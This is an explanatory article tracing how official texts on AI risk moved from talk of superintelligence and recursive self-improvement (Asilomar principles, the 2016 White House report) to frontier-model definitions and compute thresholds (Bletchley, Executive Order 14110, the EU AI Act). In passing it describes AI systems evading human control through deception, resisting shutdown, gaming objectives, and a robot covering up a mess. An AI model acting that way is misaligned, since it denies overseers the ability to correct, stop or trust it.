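# How official texts on AI risk moved from superintelligence (2017) to frontier models (2023)

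## The two vocabularies and the texts that used them

Writers on the gravest risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have used two vocabularies. Around 2017, the researchers most concerned with the worst outcomes wrote of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. They also wrote of recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI with little or no human work, and of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In 2023, governments took up the subject but wrote instead of frontier models, of the help such models might give someone making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network, and of levels of ability at which developers would have to take precautions. At least one of the older terms has since come back. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand*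 (2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warns about AI systems that "could build themselves without human control, known as Recursive Self Improvement".

An official text is a document that a government, parliament or intergovernmental body has issued or adopted. Its framing is the choice of words that determines what counts as the problem, its cause and its remedy. According to *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, a term brings analogies into a debate before anyone drafts a rule. Once the term is in a statute, it determines what the law covers and what an agency may enforce, and courts may give it an ordinary meaning that the experts never intended. The review cites the "high-performance computer" of American export controls in the 1990s as a cautionary case. Regulators set the threshold at 195 million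 theoretical operations per second, but had to raise it six times within a decade as chips got faster.

### The older vocabulary

The vocabulary of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement also includes artificial general intelligence (AGI) and self-replication. AGI is AI about as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Self-replication means that a model makes working copies of itself. The term often appears in the same sentence as self-improvement, but the copies need not be better than the original.

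The argument that ties these terms together is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good hoped for this and thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers did not always include this condition. Vinge quotes it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky ends the quotation just before it. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described what happens if the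 condition fails. People might mistakenly give the first superintelligence a goal that leads it to destroy them. For example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued at length that such a system would be hard to control and could take over the world to reach its goals, and it did much to bring the worry to a wide public.

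The 2002 paper also first defined existential risk, as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom did not count a world war with conventional weapons as existential, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm short of extinction, and some laws set a numerical minimum for that harm. Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence and genetically engineered pathogens as separate ways the world could end. Texts that use the newer vocabulary connect the two by describing AI systems that help a person make such a pathogen.

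### The newer vocabulary

A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the most capable level of its time, though some legal definitions also require that it could be dangerous. Misuse is harm that a person does deliberately with the help of an AI system. Governments worry most about misuse involving cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or hazards. Rules for frontier models usually start to apply at a threshold, such as a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must take set precautions.

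The remaining term, loss of control, belongs to both vocabularies. In its plainest sense, it means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, but official definitions differ on how complete or lasting the loss must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two of them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review written for governments, requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A system that obeys shutdown commands only some of the time could meet the European definition without coming close to meeting the report's. The report's 2026 edition changed the wording to cases in which regaining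 control is "either extremely costly or impossible", which also covers a system that people know how to stop, but only at enormous expense.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this last definition because it confines the term to catastrophic and existential cases, which, according to the paper, need a different kind of emergency response. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the more basic objection that writers on the subject often do not explain what control is. It also argues that enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI system gaining it. The European definition includes both self-replication and self-improvement in its list of possible sources of the risk, so the older terms survived in an official text of 2025 as causes of a risk with a newer name.

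### The Asilomar principles

The best-known statement of the older vocabulary is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference at Asilomar, California, on 5–8 January 2017. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff drafted a list from existing reports on AI and revised it after surveying invitees. At the conference, small groups rewrote the principles, sometimes producing competing versions of the same one, and the organisers then polled everyone on each version. They kept only the versions that at least 90% of participants supported, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Gizmodo reported that the discussions were often contentious.

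Most of the 23 principles deal with matters such as research funding, privacy, transparency and autonomous weapons. The last five come under the heading "Longer-term Issues":

- Principle 19, Capability Caution, asks people not to make strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since experts do not agree on any.
- Principle 20, Importance, asks for care and resources on the scale of what advanced AI could be, "a profound change in the history of life on Earth".
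- Principle 21, Risks, requires planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of a risk, especially a catastrophic or existential one.
- Principle 22, Recursive Self-Improvement, requires strict safety and control measures for AI systems whose designers mean them to improve or copy themselves recursively, if rapid growth in quality or quantity could follow.
- Principle 23, Common Good, asks that anyone developing superintelligence do so only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for all humanity, rather than for one state or organisation.

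None of the five principles calls for a halt to AI development. Principle 23 treats superintelligence as a possibility and sets conditions for developing it.

The Asilomar AI Principles gathered signatures quickly. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, whose researchers had helped to develop the principles, counted more than 1,500 by the end of January (CSER, 2017), and the total has since reached 5,720. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among the signatories. Several of them had also sat on a conference panel titled "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?", which is the first video listed in the institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

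Not every signatory agreed with the principles' emphasis. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted principle 19 as a matter of scientific caution but told the Future of Life Institute that it seemed to imply an immediate danger of superhuman AI, which he thought a distraction. He worried more about job loss. He also worried more about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill Americans than about a system deciding to do so on its own. The terrorist scenario is an example of misuse, which governments would put near the centre of their texts six years later. The principles use the word "misuse" once, in a general statement of designers' responsibilities, and do not mention biological weapons.

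### Four parts of a risk text

Two texts can both use the word "risk" and have little else in common, so it helps to compare their four main parts: the system named, the way it leads to harm, the severity of that harm, and the trigger, or the fact that brings a duty into force. Principles 21 and 22 are a good first example because they are the only two of the five that use "must" instead of "should".

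| Part | Principle 21 | Principle 22 |
|---|---|---|
| System named | AI systems of any kind | AI systems designed to self-improve or self-replicate recursively |
| Route to harm | None given | Rapid growth in quality or quantity |
| Severity | Any, but especially catastrophic or existential | None given |
| Trigger for a duty | The expected impact of the risk | The system's design, if rapid growth could follow |
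| Resulting duty | Planning and mitigation in proportion | Strict safety and control measures |

Principle 21 considers only the severity of risks, measured by expected impact, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion deaths therefore counts as much as the certain loss of a million lives, so a remote danger can require a great deal of work now. But the principle does not specify who should estimate the probability or how anyone could check the estimate.

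Principle 22 applies under a condition that an inspector could at least look for. It is broader than its title because "quantity" covers self-replication, so a mediocre program that copied itself fast enough would qualify without being superintelligent. It is also narrower than it first appears, because the duty depends on what the system's makers designed it to do. Read literally, it would not cover a model that gained the ability to improve itself as a side effect of ordinary training. Neither principle specifies who owes the duty or who enforces it. A conference could leave out these details, but a legislature that wants to bind a company has to include them.

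### Private texts and official texts

Comparing the Asilomar principles with the best-known texts of 2023 means comparing two kinds of author as well as two dates. The Asilomar principles came from a private meeting, whose participants could publish whatever they were willing to sign. The best-known texts of 2023 came from governments, above all the declaration from the summit at Bletchley Park, where Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, also announced the creation of what is now the AI Security Institute (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). Ministers have to defend their words before a parliament and agree them with other states. A fair comparison therefore also needs official texts from the earlier period, such as the 2016 White House report on AI.

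The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), a resolution known as ACR 215, is an official text that uses the older vocabulary. It reproduces all 23 principles word for word, including those that mention superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and it passed without opposition. But the principles appear as a quotation in the preamble, and the legislators' own wording mentions image recognition, autonomous vehicles and the disruption of fields such as healthcare and law. In the operative clause, the Legislature only "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values and creates no duties. The resolution's sponsor, Kevin Kiley, told the Future of Life Institute that it would help reinforce California's competitive edge. The resolution shows that elected politicians could vote for the older vocabulary in 2018, but it is weaker evidence that they had taken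 in the argument behind it.

The older words did not disappear in 2023, and the vocabulary changed mainly in the official texts of national governments. In August 2023 the California Assembly voted 74 to 0 for a new resolution supporting the Asilomar principles, which then went to a Senate committee, as Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) records. An analysis for an Assembly committee described the resolution as "virtually identical" to the 2018 one and the principles as relevant as ever. Outside government, hundreds of AI experts and company leaders had signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than it had at Asilomar and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public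 support.

The main texts of the decade, official except where the entry says "private":

- October 2016: *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, White House report
- January 2017: Asilomar AI Principles (private)
- July 2017: New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, China's State Council
- September 2018: ACR 215, California's resolution in support of the Asilomar principles
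- May 2019: AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)
- September 2021: National AI Strategy, United Kingdom
- March 2023: open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems (private)
- May 2023: Statement on AI Risk (private)
- October 2023: Executive Order 14110 on AI, United States
- November 2023: Bletchley Declaration
- June 2024: AI Act, European Union
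- January 2025: first International AI Safety Report
- July 2025: Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, European Union
- September 2025: SB 53, California's statute on frontier models
- February 2026: second International AI Safety Report
- 29 November 2026: letter on the growing risks of AI from the AI Security Institute (2026) to Andy Burnham
- 30 November 2026: Burnham's call for humans to remain in control of AI, from the Prime Minister's Office

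## How governments answered talk of superintelligence, 2016 to 2021

Governments were writing about superintelligence before the Asilomar conference met. Between 2016 and 2021, they usually mentioned the idea, said it was decades away and left it to researchers. The White House published the fullest example of this response in the last months of Barack Obama's presidency and, unlike most later texts, gave an argument for it.

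### The White House report

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016, three months before Asilomar. Its subcommittee on machine learning prepared the report after five public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses. Most of the report covers research funding, jobs, self-driving cars, drones and fairness, but one page describes Good's 1965 argument about an intelligence explosion, in which machines "quickly race far ahead of humans in intelligence". If computers also controlled many critical systems, humans might end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst".

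This passage contains three of the four parts of a risk text: a system (superintelligent general AI), a route to harm (self-improvement, followed by control over critical systems) and the greatest possible severity. It lacks the fourth, a trigger for a duty. The council's Committee on Technology concluded that long-term concerns about such machines "should have little impact on current policy". The surrounding wording prepares the reader for that conclusion. The council called the scenario "dystopian" and linked it to science fiction and industry leaders' pronouncements, but attributed the "more positive view", of AI systems as helpers and teammates, to "many researchers".

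Part of the committee's case was about timing. The covering letter calls it "very unlikely" that machines will match human intelligence across the board within 20 years, that is, by 2036. The report puts general AI at least decades away and describes this as the consensus of private-sector experts. The evidence it cites is less settled. One footnote gives a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries ahead. The report also cites a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which half of the AI researchers thought general AI at least 50% likely by 2040. That is compatible with the letter only if much of the probability falls between 2036 and 2040. Another footnote mentions a review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips, which weakens the committee's own forecast as much as any other.

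### Whether the same policies suit both cases

The committee had a second argument, which seems not to depend on any forecast. It claimed that the right policies for the near to medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on longer-term capabilities. The government should do both anyway, so it does not need to decide whether superintelligence is a real danger. Decision theorists call this sure-thing reasoning, in which a person who would choose the same act whether or not an event occurs can ignore the event's probability.

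The reasoning is valid if the same act is best in both cases, as it is for some technical research. The report discusses *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to clean faster, or cover up a mess instead of removing it. A method that prevents such behaviour would be useful in both a household robot and a far more capable machine. On other questions, the two cases require different policies.

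| Policy question | If the fears are groundless | If the fears are justified |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Support whatever advances AI fastest | Put safety research ahead of work that brings general AI closer |
| News of progress from companies | Voluntary reports are enough | The government needs power to demand reports |
| Timing of safety checks | Before deployment | Before and during training as well |
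| Competition between developers | Encourage it | Restrain it where it leads developers to skip precautions |

The council asked for a steady increase in funding for AI research, with an emphasis on basic and "long-term, high-risk" work. The government was already spending about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI research. If general AI is dangerous, some of that spending shortens the time left to learn how to control it. The council recommended only that industry keep the government informed about general progress, including the likelihood of reaching milestones soon, but it noted that competition might make commercial labs more secretive. A voluntary system would probably fail first at the company nearest a breakthrough, because that company would have the most to lose by disclosing its progress.

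The most important difference is over safety checks. Under the council's rule, nobody should deploy a system without "justified confidence" that it is safe and controllable. This is almost enough for a driverless car, because a car that stays on a test track cannot hurt the public. But a machine much more intelligent than its makers might do harm during testing. A government that believed this would want rules about building such machines, and the report proposed none.

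The argument also assumes that a government could change course in time, which is itself a forecast. Obama made this assumption explicit in an interview with *Wired* that year. If general intelligence appeared on the horizon over three or five decades, he said, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". The council planned for this by asking its subcommittee to watch for milestones and report to senior officials. That plan suits gradual progress, which a footnote in the report describes as plausible, but not an intelligence explosion, because the last milestone might come only shortly before the explosion itself.

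Researchers at the workshops suggested three kinds of milestone. One was success at broad, loosely structured tasks, such as a robot that does housework as well as a person. Another was a single method that does the work of several. The third was solving a technical challenge. The most often cited was transfer learning, in which a model that has learned to translate English into Spanish can quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or to write poetry in Russian. That description nearly fits a foundation model, the kind of system that governments would worry about in 2023. The council did not attach any policy to reaching a milestone, so officials would receive a report and then decide what to do.

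The committee could fairly have replied that in 2016 nobody had a system that justified strict rules on training. Broad controls would mainly have restricted harmless work. The organisations most worried about superintelligence did not ask for such controls in their responses to the consultation either.

### What experts told the White House

MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes excerpts from the responses. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that was then doing mathematical research on how to control AI systems more capable than people. The excerpts show that experts understood the word "superintelligence" in different ways, but because MIRI selected passages about safety and long-term outcomes, they do not show how many of the 161 respondents cared about the subject.

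The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about "superintelligent AI" as Bostrom's book presented it. It thought successes at narrow problems, such as DeepMind's Go-playing program, had given people the false impression that AI systems had general intelligence. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computer scientists, wrote that superintelligence was decades away "and might never be realized". It complained that the media featured "celebrity non-experts" and worried that exaggerated hopes and fears would lead to a backlash against AI research. Both societies represent people who depend on research funding, so they had a reason besides the science to dislike the word. Still, officials would naturally consult them about mainstream opinion,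 and the council's conclusion is close to theirs.

The AAAI rejected talk of superintelligence but still called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, arguing that losing control of an AI system is "no different" from losing control of other autonomous systems. It also suggested that the government consider legal limits on the speed and scale of machine decisions in some settings, and gave high-speed financial trading as an example of a dangerous race to decide faster. The AAAI was already using the phrase "loss of control", which later official texts would adopt.

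Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, asked for research instead of limits and named four "shovel ready" topics:

- Scalable oversight: keeping a learning algorithm on course when human feedback becomes rare.
- Interruptibility: removing an algorithm's incentive to resist people who want to stop it.
- Reward hacking: preventing an algorithm from taking its objective so literally that it finds a destructive shortcut.
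- Value learning: working out what people want without asking them directly, even when they are not perfectly rational.

Each topic is a part of the control problem from Bostrom's book, restated as a question that a machine-learning researcher could start working on without believing that superintelligence is near.

MIRI sent in two responses. Nate Soares wrote that a system might pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals were not quite what people had intended. Soares distinguished this concern from the Hollywood version, in which a machine becomes conscious and rebels. Andrew Critch argued that researchers needed a theory that would let them reason about a superintelligent machine before running it, "even in testing phases", rather than building something and seeing what happens.

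On policy, however, Soares's response recommended "against broad regulatory interventions", because experts were so uncertain about the future and AI could do so much good in the meantime. It asked for technical research and, in the long term, incentives for developers to cooperate rather than race. When the council's report appeared, MIRI called it "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI reasonable. This is good evidence for the committee's claim that the two cases called for the same policies, at least in 2016. It is weaker evidence about the following decade, because the advice on races already went beyond what a government that didn't fear superintelligence would need to do.

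Business and free-market groups were more dismissive. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote in 2016 that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient, an idea Soares had disowned. But it already accepted misuse as a subject for policy, and saw a need to examine how people might use AI harmfully, "whether through error or malicious intent". The Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, advised officials not to discuss AI in alarming terms when nobody could quantify the risk.

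### European and British texts

In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament acknowledged that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. But it asked the European Commission to address more immediate problems, especially who should be liable when a robot causes damage.

*AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, gave superintelligence even less space than the White House had. Its summary describes many of the hopes and fears about AI as "out of kilter with reality". The committee had discussed superintelligent machines but believed that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing", such as prejudice in automated decisions and the power of companies that hold large amounts of data. The Lords went further than the White House, which had argued that policy need not depend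 on whether the fears were justified. They decided that the fears were unjustified, but the summary gives no argument for this.

The committee also thought it too early for AI-specific regulation and preferred to rely on existing regulators. But it wanted research funders to require applicants to show awareness of how others might misuse their work, and it asked the government to consider AI in its cybersecurity strategy. It recommended a global summit on norms for AI, five years before the one at Bletchley Park.

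One of the committee's proposals does bear on loss of control, namely that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people. UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn’t turn on us?* (2018) treated this as the main recommendation and presented the committee's proposed code as a way to reduce the risks of "AI outstripping human intelligence", although the committee had just played that prospect down. The proposal allows no exceptions, but like the Asilomar principle on self-improvement, it would not cover an ability that a system acquired without anyone choosing to grant it.

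The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) made the most use of the older vocabulary. The European Commission had set up the 52-member group in June 2018 to advise it, and the draft lists the Asilomar principles among the earlier work it draws on. Under the heading "Potential longer-term concerns", the group mentioned artificial consciousness, machines that make and act on their own moral judgements, and "Unsupervised Recursively Self-Improving Artificial General Intelligence". According to a footnote, an AGI system that builds a more powerful successor might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had put those values in carefully, because its goals are not guaranteed to survive the process. The White House report had warned that people might fail to understand or control such machines, but had not described a mechanism like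 this one.

The group nevertheless reached much the same practical conclusion as in Washington. It placed such scenarios in "the very distant future" and thought that their probability might be very low and their harm very high. It recommended spending resources on reducing uncertainty about them. At the start of the passage, the group acknowledged that the text had proved "highly controversial" among the members, who had not agreed on how far its contents were a concern.

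More than 500 people commented during a six-week public consultation, and they disagreed along the same lines as the group's members, according to Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she called the question of whether to include AGI and artificial moral agents "the most blatant example" of conflicting comments.

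In the final guidelines of April 2019, the group moved its critical concerns out of the chapter on ethical principles and into a closing section of examples. It kept a shorter passage calling for regular assessment of longer-term concerns, but dropped the explanation of recursive self-improvement. AGI and superintelligence appear only in a footnote, which records that many people consider them unrealistic. The group had not refuted the argument in its draft, but it needed a text that 52 people could sign, and removing the disputed terms from the main text was probably the easiest way to get one.

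The UK government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 departed from the usual answer in one sentence, which says that the government takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously and does not put AGI decades away or mention science fiction. "Non-aligned" means that the system's goals do not match what people want. But the next paragraph turns to risks that the government must consider "here and now", such as deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on critical infrastructure.

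The strategy also made officials responsible for the long-term risk, which earlier texts had left mostly to researchers. The Office for AI, a government unit, would coordinate work across departments to assess it, and ministers promised more precise and timely monitoring of AI progress. Central government would work with the national security agencies to consider "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue". These measures placed no duties on developers, and the strategy promised a "pro-innovation" position on regulation. Safety advocates were still pleased. One comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of them write, begins "It's great that they explicitly mention A(G)I Safety and Catastrophic Risks".

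### California's two resolutions

California's resolution supporting the Asilomar principles passed the Assembly in June 2018 and the Senate in August (Plural Policy, *ACR 215*, 2018). It formally endorsed the older vocabulary of superintelligence in the same year that the House of Lords said fears of AI were out of line with reality.

California's 2023 attempt to repeat the resolution, ACR 96, failed. Both houses must agree to a concurrent resolution. The Assembly passed ACR 96 unanimously on 14 August, and the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee on 23 August. CalMatters (2023), a news organisation that tracks Californian legislation, records no further action and lists the resolution as "Failed". AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024. The two-year legislative session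 ended that day, so this is probably the date the resolution lapsed rather than the date it was adopted.

The Senate's inaction on ACR 96 does not clearly show that legislators had turned against the older words. Plural Policy's *SCR 17* (2023) describes a resolution that backed the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which covers automated systems already in use. It passed the Assembly on the same day as ACR 96 and took effect the day ACR 96 went to committee. But it had started in the Senate and passed there in February, so it did not need to go through another house. According to CalMatters, a third resolution, which would have urged the federal government to impose a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, did not get past its first Assembly committee. It was the only one of the three that called for developers to stop doing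 something.

The Assembly's vote is also poor evidence that members had weighed the danger. ACR 96 passed on the consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial items that members approve together. The committee analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, states that the resolution "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" described in the May 2023 statement on extinction. It also reprints all 23 principles, including the one that requires planning for "catastrophic or existential risks".

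## From superintelligence to the frontier model as the thing regulated

California's failed resolution on a pause had one advantage over the Asilomar principles because it concerned AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and anyone could try GPT-4 to see roughly what that meant. There was no superintelligent system to try. A legislator could define superintelligence, but no official could have tested whether a system fitted the definition, and no company could have known whether its next model would.

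### What a law needs from its target

A rule about a category of product works only if people can tell which products belong to it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on how statutes and regulations might define the term, explains that when the category is unclear, cautious companies do more than the law requires, others break it without knowing, and many disputes about its scope end up in court.

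If a law covers the development of a model as well as its release, the developer has to know before training starts whether the law will apply. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) therefore suggested that a legal definition could refer to the inputs to training, such as data, algorithms and computing power, instead of the abilities of the finished model. Such a law would be especially hard to apply to superintelligence, because the only sure evidence that a system is superintelligent would come from the system itself, too late for a rule about building it.

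Laws can deal with things that do not exist yet. Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, although nobody had cloned a person. The ban was workable because it named an act that a court could recognise: placing in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. Nobody knows which act would produce a superintelligence. The closest equivalent is probably a very large training run. Governments eventually wrote rules about those, but they called the result a frontier model.

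### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "frontier AI" was in use for about five years before it was associated with danger. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the phrase's history, uses news and academic databases to trace it to around 2018. Several of the earliest examples are Chinese. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that Wan Gang, China's science minister, wanted to train experts to tackle "key and frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest academic article the post lists under "frontier AI" is a 2019 article on medicine by Chinese researchers. Another Chinese paper from that year, on finance, listed expert systems among its "frontier" technologies, although programmers had been building them for decades. In these early uses, "frontier" meant little more than "advanced" and usually described research rather than a class of models.

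In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, a critic of the agenda for the Bletchley summit, wrote that OpenAI had coined the term. The blog post's examples show that the phrase is older, but Stilgoe was partly right, because OpenAI helped give it a new meaning. The paper by Anderljung and colleagues, published in July 2023, defined a frontier model as a very capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to put public safety at severe risk. OpenAI employed several of its 24 authors and published the paper on its own website. Others worked for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks.

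Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, defines frontier models as large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", and the definition does not mention danger. Read literally, it excludes every existing model, because even the most advanced one cannot exceed its own capabilities. The Forum has since adopted a looser definition. Under its *Our mission*, a model counts if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum uses the definition to decide which companies may join, and chose a broad one so that more companies could.

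The British government adopted the word "frontier" in September. It had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in April, and on 7 September it renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). The taskforce's first progress report gave two examples of the risks behind the change. AI that approached human ability at writing software could increase cybersecurity threats, and AI that became better at modelling biology could increase biosecurity threats. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement made on 19 September, said the government had changed the name to acknowledge the taskforce's role in evaluating "systems which could pose significant risks to public safety and global security".

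The government's definition, which UKTN (2023) reported on the day of the renaming, covered foundation models with dangerous capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Anderljung and two co-authors had used almost exactly those words in a research group's blog post in July, two months before the British government adopted them to describe the purpose of its taskforce.

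### Two definitions of a frontier model

The UK government's September definition of frontier AI was based on danger, but the government changed it before the summit. *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", which defines them relative to other models.

In the summer of 2023, GPT-4 easily met the relative definition of a frontier model but probably did not meet the definition based on danger. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, names the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples of the frontier. Anderljung and colleagues, however, wrote that the models then in use did "not yet appear to possess" capabilities that posed severe risks as they had defined them. The word "could" in their definition leaves some doubt, since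 an untested model might always turn out to be dangerous. They chose the word because many of the precautions they proposed have to start before anyone knows what a model can do, and they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might qualify.

A model can also meet the risk-based definition without meeting the relative one. Suppose that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that three years after its release dozens of models are better at everything. The older model is no longer at the frontier in the relative sense, but it is just as dangerous as before. Toner and Fist pointed out in *Regulating the AI Frontier* that a definition based on risk would in time cover models far behind the state of the art, which is not what most people understand by "frontier".

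They still thought the relative definition more practical for regulation. They had run workshops on the question in the summer of 2023 and concluded that governments should begin by finding out what the newest models could do, perhaps through a compulsory register. A relative definition suits that purpose because it follows the models people know least about. However, it always covers some models, even if every model is harmless, and it stops covering a dangerous model once enough competitors have overtaken it. A definition based on danger fits the reason for having a law, but someone has to decide how much danger justifies regulation. Anderljung and colleagues considered letting an expert regulator keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but worried that the list would grow until it overburdened developers.

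Neither definition deals well with specialised systems. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The program was capable of harm but was not a frontier model under either definition, because it did only one kind of work. They left such systems to more targeted laws, arguing that anyone who builds one for a dangerous purpose can foresee the harm. The British government kept a few specialised systems within the summit's scope because it could not be sure how general the riskiest future systems would be.

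### The American definition

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, uses neither "frontier" nor "superintelligence" for its target. Its term is "dual-use foundation model", where "dual-use" is the usual word in export control for technology with both civilian and military applications. The full definition, printed in the Federal Register (2023), has five conditions:

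- The developer trained the model on broad data.
- The training generally used self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data without human labels.
- The model has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- People can apply it across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or "could be easily modified" to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

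The order gives three examples of such performance: "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets; and permitting the model to evade human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". The order introduces these examples with "such as", so other serious risks could also qualify.

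The examples closely resemble those Anderljung and colleagues gave in July. Their paper also listed biological and chemical weapons in the hands of non-experts, offensive cyber capabilities, and evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". The order added radiological and nuclear weapons and omitted the paper's fourth example, highly persuasive disinformation. A model meets the order's definition even if the company has added safeguards to stop users from reaching its dangerous abilities, presumably because a determined user might remove the safeguards.

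This definition is based on how dangerous a model is, and as Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out, a developer cannot apply such a definition with any confidence before training. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for deciding who had to report. Until then, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

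Anderljung and colleagues had already suggested 10²⁶ operations as a possible threshold, which they estimated would cost about $100 million or more. They favored a numerical threshold partly because any developer who could spend that much could also afford to comply. They also proposed a firm exemption below it, so that universities and small companies would not have to wonder whether the law applied to them.

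A company that crossed the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights (its parameters), how it protected them from theft, and how the model had performed when testers tried to make it do harm, but it did not have to stop. Until official guidance on testing appeared, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, among other subjects. Owners of computing clusters that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days, though real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum speed.

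### Thresholds in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a comparable category, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, taking into account benchmark results, the number of users and other criteria. The American interim rule did not cover general-purpose models below 10²⁶ operations. European providers have to assess and reduce the risks of their models and report serious incidents, while the American duty was mainly to disclose.

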